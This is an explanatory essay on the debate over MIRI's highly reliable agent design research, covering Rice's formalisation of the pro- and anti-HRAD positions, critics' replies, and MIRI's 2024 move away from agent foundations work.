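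**Does such a theory exist?** Shah doubted that MIRI would ever have one. Rice wrote that Paul Christiano "seems to" reject this premise too, and was right to hedge, having learned Christiano's view through a summary by Taylor. In 2017 Taylor had listed eighteen intuitions behind the disagreement between Christiano and MIRI, the last of which is that the details of good reasoning may be "messy". Biology has some large-scale regularities, such as evolution, but simple rules do not describe most of it, and cognition may be similar. Researchers who tried to formalise how people think had not always produced the most capable AI, and the success of deep learning suggested that systems usually do better by learning their own rules.

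Other items on the list, however, give Christiano reasons for his research that would hold even if a tidy theory of rationality exists. He thinks almost every technical problem is either tractable or impossible for some good reason, so researchers should alternate between proposing solutions and looking for an obstacle that defeats a whole class of them. Nobody had found such an obstacle to taking whatever AI technique works best and making an equally powerful aligned version, so he thought people should try that first. Taylor also reported that Christiano mostly agreed with MIRI that simple rules of reasoning can work well even on questions whose answers nobody can quickly check, such as the state of a distant galaxy. He favoured theoretical research on that problem, though not MIRI's version of it.

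In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an interview from August 2019, Christiano gave at least a one-in-three chance that people would solve the alignment problem on paper in advance, and he thought MIRI's estimate was far lower. MIRI's researchers tended to tell him that his proposals only moved the "core difficulty" around, but he was not yet convinced that one existed. Rice may be right that Christiano expects good reasoning to be messy, but Christiano was more hopeful than MIRI about what theory could do for alignment.

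Taylor's list also included a reply from MIRI's side to the point about messiness, which was that something that looks messy can have simple principles nobody has found yet. Her example was minimax, a rule for games in which a player assumes the opponent will make the most damaging reply and chooses the move whose worst outcome is least bad. In principle, people could have discovered it by observing their own thoughts while playing. This shows that one kind of planning has a simple core, but a game with fixed rules and a clear winner is about the most favourable case there could be.

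**Would anyone be able to use it?** Daniel Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given MIRI a grant. Rice uses his 2017 assessment as an example of the objection that even a precise theory would not be enough. Dewey accepted much of MIRI's argument, including that AIXI was unsatisfying and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI system if they had no description of how it worked that justified confidence in it. But he doubted that HRAD would provide that description.

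He had not found a single instance of anyone using a complete axiomatic description of an AI system to fix or avoid a problem in it. AIXI and Solomonoff induction, the obvious candidates, did not seem to have been useful for this, although two accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work. Engineers would also need to approximate the theory in a practical system, and the approximations might require too many resources or lose the properties that made the theory attractive. Even a correct description could be unhelpful. A neural network that learns to predict its inputs may be approximating Solomonoff induction in some sense, but knowing this may not help anyone explain how the network works or might fail.

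Dewey also relied on expert opinion. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review five HRAD papers, and had consulted its own technical advisers. It concluded that the research had little potential to reduce risk compared with other technical work, but called this conclusion "particularly tentative". Dewey considered whether MIRI's unusual style and position outside academia had put the experts off. He thought something like this had kept most philosophers from taking up MIRI's decision theory. A few who had seriously evaluated it had convinced him that it was a significant advance. But he had no similar group of AI researchers vouching for HRAD, and the reviewers mostly seemed to have understood what they read.

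Dewey estimated about a 20 per cent chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI by the time advanced AI became possible, if they had done relatively little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10 per cent after accounting for other research. The alternative he had most hope for was training AI systems to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of, and if that worked, he thought HRAD would have little to add. Dewey counts as anti-HRAD by Rice's definition, but he still wanted to fund some of the research because few others would, and because he thought a 10 per cent chance justified spending enough to find out whether he was wrong.

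Soares replied in the comments to Dewey, who had attributed to MIRI the belief that even minor mistakes in the design of an advanced AI are likely to be catastrophic. Soares preferred to say that many mistakes that seem small early on can make a system extremely difficult to align later. He compared them to the decision in the early 1970s to have the programming language C mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of recording its length at the start. If the zero is missing, a program can run on into whatever is stored next in memory, and mistakes of this kind were still a major source of security holes decades later. Soares did not think an AGI's code had to be free of bugs. He expected a seriously flawed design would most likely just fail to work.

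As for the missing precedents, Soares thought AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field was already using, such as a preference for simple hypotheses. He pointed instead to Shannon, Turing and Thomas Bayes. Machine-learning researchers find it useful to justify their methods in Bayesian terms, and he expected a good account of logical uncertainty to be useful in a similar way. But Dewey already credited basic science in other fields with an outstanding record. He was looking for a complete axiomatic description of an AI system that had helped with a real one. The Bayesian example is not such a description, because researchers use Bayes's ideas to judge and improve methods they mostly found by other means. It is a better precedent for the first case than for building an agent from the ground up.

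### Third case: predicting any agent

In the third case, the theory is precise enough for people to predict roughly how any agent will act, including one produced by opaque machine learning. Rice took the contrast between building and predicting agents from Demski, without being sure of having understood it as Demski meant it, and expressed it in logic. Let P(x) mean that people can understand and predict, in a satisfying way, how agent x will act. The second case requires ∃x P(x), meaning that P(x) is true for at least one agent. Designers need only one such AGI, and they can choose a design because it is easy to understand. The third case requires ∀x P(x), meaning that P(x) is true for every agent, including those whose makers never tried to make them understandable.

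The advantage of such a theory is that people could apply it to whatever AI gets built, without having to persuade the leading developers to change their methods. Taylor noticed the same ambition in Christiano's research. Christiano wants a way to turn arbitrary AI capabilities into aligned ones, and "arbitrary" also means "for all". However, a theory that predicts every agent would not by itself provide a safe design. People could use it to test candidate designs, but would still have to come up with one that passed.

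Rice mostly doubted that MIRI held the third case, but thought some critics might believe it did. Demski had written that he could see how Ngo would read claims about precisely understanding rationality as much stronger claims about predicting agents in general. Dewey may have made the same assumption, though Rice found it hard to tell. Bensinger shared Rice's doubt and wrote that he did not expect anyone to have such a theory in the critical period when AGI is a new technology. Rice and Manheim later reported that no MIRI researcher seemed to have argued for the third case.

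John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher outside MIRI, endorsed the third case. He commented that this was mainly what he was working towards and that he expected the problem to be directly solvable. He thought the third case was enough to make HRAD-style research the highest priority, but that the research would deserve that priority even without it. He later explained to Rice and Manheim that he meant "predictive" in the sense in which statistical mechanics is predictive. A physicist could in principle calculate everything about a gas from quantum mechanics, but nobody can follow that many particles in practice, so physicists need statistical mechanics to predict much of interest.

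Vanessa Kosoy thought the third case was too ambitious, because analysing arbitrary code is almost always intractable. She cited Rice's theorem, which is named after Henry Gordon Rice, not Issa Rice. The theorem covers any property of what a program computes, rather than of how its code is written, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has such a property.

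The theorem rules out, for example, a universal test for whether a program will ever produce a forbidden output. It still allows people to analyse a particular program, or a class of programs designed to be easy to analyse, and to use tests that sometimes return "don't know" or forecasts that are usually right. The theorem also does not apply to a program with fixed limits on its input, memory and running time, because someone could in principle run it on every input. This would take impossibly long for a large neural network, so Kosoy's point about tractability still holds there.

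She concluded that researchers would need at least some constraints on the agent's design, which would bring the third case closer to the second. Wentworth's comparison suggests another way to weaken "for all". Some arrangements of the molecules in a gas would send them all into one corner of the box, but these arrangements are so rare that a physicist can ignore them and still predict the pressure.

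## The combined formula, what it leaves out, and what happened afterwards

Rice ended the post by joining the three cases into one logical statement built from five claims:

- A: Work on aligning machine-learning systems directly is not promising.
- B: Even an imprecise theory of rationality helps people align AGI.
- C: People can find a precise theory of rationality.
- D: People can use a precise theory of rationality to help align AGI.
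- E: People can find a precise theory that predicts how an arbitrary agent will behave.

The strong pro-HRAD position is A and (B or (C and D) or E). Claim B comes from the first case, C and D from the second, and E from the third. The "or" is inclusive, so more than one case may hold. The anti-HRAD position is the negation, (not A) or ((not B) and (not C or not D) and (not E)). It holds if direct work on machine learning is promising or if all three cases for HRAD fail.

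### Which claim to settle first

The formula is true in 13 of the 32 possible true-or-false combinations of its five claims. A has to be true, which leaves 16 combinations. In three of those, the part in brackets is false because B and E are both false and C and D are not both true.

In the worst case, people have to settle all five claims. In Rice's example, two people agree that A and C are true and that B and D are false, but they still can't say which position is right until they settle E. If they had agreed that A and B were both true, C, D and E would have made no difference. Rice therefore suggested thinking about which claim to take up first.

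Some invented numbers show how much the order can matter. Suppose the five claims are independent and that A has a probability of 0.5, B 0.3, C 0.4, D 0.5 and E 0.05. All three cases fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.53, so at least one holds with probability 0.47. Multiplying by the probability of A gives about 0.23 for the whole formula. Learning that B is true would raise this to 0.50, and learning that B is false would lower it to 0.12. Learning that E is true would also raise it to 0.50, but the chance of that is only one in twenty, and learning that E is false would barely change it (0.22). Someone who went through the claims from A to E, skipping any that no longer mattered, would have to settle 2.3 of them on average, compared with 3.7 going from E to A.

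In this example, A is the best claim to start with, since there is an even chance that settling it ends the argument. But it may also be the hardest to settle, because it concerns the prospects of another field of research. The claims are also not really independent. A theory that predicted every agent would presumably count as a precise theory of rationality, so E would imply C. If even an imprecise theory helps, a precise one should too, so B would imply D. With those two implications, only 18 combinations of truth values are possible, and the formula is true in six of them.

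Rice also suggested asking proponents which case they hold, so that everyone can ignore the rest. Rob Bensinger commented that the first two cases sounded about right, which would let people drop E. In the example, dropping E lowers the formula's result by only about one percentage point.

### What the formula leaves out

Neither Rice nor the commenters tested the formula against the positions it is meant to express, and it doesn't match them in a few places, including its use of claim E. Rice paired C with D because a precise theory might exist and still be useless, but E has no such condition attached. If someone found a theory that could predict any agent but needed a thousand years of computing to analyse one neural network, E would be true, and the formula would make HRAD the top priority as long as A was also true. Adding D as a condition would fix this, but if E implies C, it would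 also make the third case redundant, because C and D would be true whenever E and D were. To keep the third case separate, E needs to be paired with its own claim about whether people could use a predictive theory in time to act on its predictions.

The formula also leaves no neutral position, because it makes one side the negation of the other. Someone who thinks HRAD is about as promising as the alternatives holds neither of the positions that Rice defined in words, but the formula still puts that person on one side. Someone who finds both kinds of research promising, but HRAD more so, counts as anti-HRAD because A is false. Someone who thinks that no technical research will work also counts as anti-HRAD, because that person accepts A but rejects all three cases. Yet that person would not agree with the anti-HRAD side that the alternatives are significantly better.

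The formula doesn't mention time, so C is true even if people find a precise theory of rationality ten years after someone builds an AGI. The participants had considered timing, though. Daniel Dewey estimated what HRAD could contribute by the time advanced AI became possible, and Bensinger doubted the third case because he thought nobody would have such a theory while AGI was new. Rice may have intended "can be found" to mean "can be found in time", but the post doesn't say so.

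### Starting from the research that will be missing

One commenter on LessWrong accounted for time by reasoning backwards from the arrival of AGI. Let R1 be all the research that mainstream AI researchers will have done by the time they create AGI. Let R2 be the minimum further research needed, in addition to R1, to make an aligned AGI. The commenter asked which of the questions people can already state and work on are most likely to be in R2. Among those, the commenter would prefer questions whose answers help with the rest of R2 and are less likely to make AGI arrive sooner.

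For example, suppose an aligned AGI requires ten results and the mainstream will supply seven. If decision theory is one of the missing three and hardly anyone is working on it, it could be an overwhelming priority even though it is only a tenth of what is needed. The commenter thought that all of Rice's cases wrongly treated HRAD as the only prerequisite for alignment. That is a little unfair to the first case, which is only that the research helps. But the commenter does describe a fourth route to the strong position, similar to MIRI's reasoning in 2014, when it chose problems that were neglected and ready to work on. The difficulty with this route is that nobody knows what R1 will contain. If AGI arrives early, R1 will be smaller, leaving a larger R2 and less time to complete it.

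Vanessa Kosoy proposed sorting theoretical work by the strength of the safety guarantee it would provide. Plan A, the strongest, requires a mathematical definition of alignment, a practical algorithm, and a proof that the algorithm is aligned, or at least the kind of evidence people have that cryptography is secure. She thought Plan A roughly matched Rice's second case.

In Plan B, researchers prove that an impractical algorithm is aligned, then argue, informally and from experiments, that a practical one is aligned too. Kosoy compared this to Q-learning, a method that learns the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Basic Q-learning stores its estimates in a table and has been proved to converge on the right values, but it is impractical for large problems. Deep Q-learning replaces the table with a neural network and works on much larger problems, but when she wrote, nobody had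 proved that it converges.

Plan C requires only enough theory to model every way alignment could fail, plus informal arguments that a given algorithm avoids them all. Kosoy's example was the VC dimension, which is the largest number of data points that a type of model can sort into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface, it is three. People usually can't compute it for a large network, but the concept still helps them think precisely about when a model is fitting noise in its data. She tentatively matched Plan C with the first case.

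She wrote that a sane civilisation would not build AGI until it could carry out Plan A, but that in the real one, people should use the best plan that is ready when competing projects become too dangerous to ignore. On this view, theory keeps some value under a deadline, because people who run out of time for a proof may still have a useful list of failure modes.

Rohin Shah was more optimistic about these plans than about HRAD, since all three are about the AI system that people eventually build. He could not see how HRAD contributed directly to any of them. Kosoy answered that human values are probably "embedded" to some extent, so a theory of embedded agency matters for defining them, and that an AI system needs an account of counterfactuals to translate what its user knows into its own terms. Both claims are specific enough to check separately. Another commenter could barely see how anyone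 would define alignment to humans mathematically, even with a complete theory of embedded agency. Someone replied with links to two attempts to do so.

### The 2022 paper and a model of AI risk

When Rice and Manheim turned the post into a paper, they named the first case "deconfusion", the second "precise specification" and the third "prediction". They also added the weaker view that the post had set aside, calling it "incidental utility". They treated precise specification and prediction as special cases of deconfusion, so an objection to deconfusion in general, such as that other research provides it more efficiently, applies to all three.

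The paper describes those three cases in stronger terms than the post. Rice had written in the post that people who stay confused are likely to get alignment wrong. In the paper, each case except incidental utility includes the claim that aligning smarter-than-human AI is impossible without the research. The formula is weaker, since it requires only that an imprecise theory "helps", even if only slightly. Rice and Manheim left incidental utility out of the formula because it supports a different conclusion, but B comes close to including it.

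Rice and Manheim did add the premise that AI safety matters, which has to be true along with A. People might reject it because they think human-level AI is impossible or because they expect AI to be aligned by default. The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that people competent enough to design such a system would also be competent enough to test it. Rice and Manheim also observed that critics could reject the prediction case by arguing that even a theory of that kind would not be enough to align an AI, but their formula requires only that people can find such a theory.

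The paper also discusses the possibility that HRAD research does harm by making AI more capable, which could bring AGI closer and leave less time for alignment. Wei Dai had raised this concern several times between 2011 and 2015 and gave it as a reason he had stopped working on decision theory. The formula does not account for this objection. HRAD could help alignment exactly as one of the cases describes and still speed up capabilities enough to make things worse overall.

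Rice and Manheim conclude that most people in the debate see value in a portfolio of approaches. This is probably true, and even Dewey wanted to fund some HRAD. But a funder who agrees still has to decide how much of the portfolio should go to HRAD.

Rice's post came out of an attempt to model the disagreement over HRAD, which was part of a larger project to map the arguments about AI risk. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) summarises the project, which put hypotheses and disagreements into a software model that can take probability estimates. The project built on an earlier diagram by Shah and Ben Cottier, who had also given Rice feedback on the post. The comments on the post produced no consensus, so the modellers used a simpler substitute for the three cases until someone could work them out further. The substitute covers whether HRAD is possible, how difficult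 it is, and whether it can succeed before machines can do almost all economically relevant work.

The model includes the deadline that Rice's formula lacks, but not the reasons for expecting the research to help. It also lists ways to avoid disaster without solving alignment in advance. People might correct course as they go, or never build such machines. The modellers had not yet represented a worldwide agreement not to build them. MIRI later made that kind of agreement its main aim.

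### MIRI's withdrawal

HRAD was no longer MIRI's main focus when Rice published the post. According to Malo Bourgon's *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute concentrated on agent foundations from 2013 and moved its main effort in 2017 to new, more engineering-heavy research directions. In December 2020, six months after the post, Nate Soares wrote that this newer work had "largely failed", a judgment that did not cover HRAD. MIRI continued to support its agent foundations researchers on a smaller scale.

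Bourgon, who had recently become MIRI's chief executive, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had become more doubtful that technical alignment research would "have time to bear fruit" unless policy gave it more time. In a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in the autumn of 2023, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. One staff member dissented in the same document, arguing that research was still MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and that its experience with agent foundations could help regulators. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) repeated that the institute doubted humanity would solve alignment in time and was relatively more hopeful about an international agreement.

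The agent foundations team, which included Scott Garrabrant, left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI said that as AI advanced, Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, had grown more pessimistic about such work "yielding significant results within the relevant timeframes". The leadership considered giving the team a different focus or hosting it as an independent group, but decided to part ways.

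Neither reason required Soares or Yudkowsky to give up any of the five claims as Rice wrote them. They could still believe that a precise theory exists, that it would help, and that direct work on machine learning is unpromising. But if "can be found" means "can be found in time", they had come to accept A and doubt all three cases. The formula would then class two of HRAD's main advocates as anti-HRAD, even though they had not come to favor the alternatives.

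Time may not have been their only reason. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the newsletter, *MIRI updates*, asked why an organisation calling for a halt would stop supporting research that people could do during it. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope" in agent foundations. Bourgon also reports in the update that Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of cognitive ability. They wanted people to enhance human intelligence first and leave the problem to the smarter humans that followed. Their doubts were about who could find the theory as well as when, so a longer deadline alone would not remove them.

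MIRI's withdrawal is strong evidence of what its leaders had come to believe, but much weaker evidence about whether the theory exists, since they gave no new argument about that. They may also be wrong about the time available. Another commenter on the newsletter wanted this kind of research to be ready for a possible period in which AI systems could help with it. If such a period comes, progress before 2024 may be a poor guide to how quickly people can finish the work. Soares and Fallenstein had warned in 2014 against handing over to AI systems questions that nobody could yet state clearly, which is a reason for people to prepare the questions beforehand.

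### Agent foundations after MIRI

Abram Demski was among those who lost their jobs. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he wrote that the decision process, and later grant and job applications, had taken up much of his research time that year. By August he had no funding but was getting back to his research. The commenter who hoped for help from AI at first thought MIRI was making a bad mistake, but then decided the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work. At that point the group had no agreed leadership or agenda, and the most likely arrangement was an umbrella organisation for individual researchers.

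The leading AI companies had not filled the gap. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Delaney, Guest and Williams sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were on improving human feedback, a category that includes iterated amplification, and 19 were on interpretability. Two were on "safety by design", which covers new kinds of intrinsically safe system and is broader than HRAD. Companies don't publish everything, so the counts are incomplete, but in their published work these companies were proceeding as if claim A were false. Delaney and colleagues saw little reason for the companies to become more interested in safety by design, and thought it might progress slowly without money or effort from governments, philanthropists or universities.

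The field has continued on a small scale. *Expert Survey* (2025), on research priorities for reliable and secure AI, includes embedded agency and decision theory among its topics. In December 2025, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, in *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, invited applications for a five-day conference at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026, which was to be the third in a series and have about 35 attendees. Richard Ngo and Alex Altair also work in the area. Ngo has written that Resolution, a well-funded organisation with broad hiring plans, could become a "rallying point" for principled alignment research. He had hoped it would put more emphasis on encouraging unusual ideas, and compared it to Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), which seemed to him to hire people for research directions it had already chosen.

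The best-known HRAD results predate Rice's post. When Rice and Manheim described what HRAD had produced, they cited logical induction from 2016, a decision theory MIRI published in 2018, and work from 2014 and 2019 on programs that cooperate after proving things about each other. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that many of its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. That would be a success under the first case, where the standard is clearer thinking. But influence on discussions doesn't show whether the ideas would reach the systems that people actually build, which was Shah's question.
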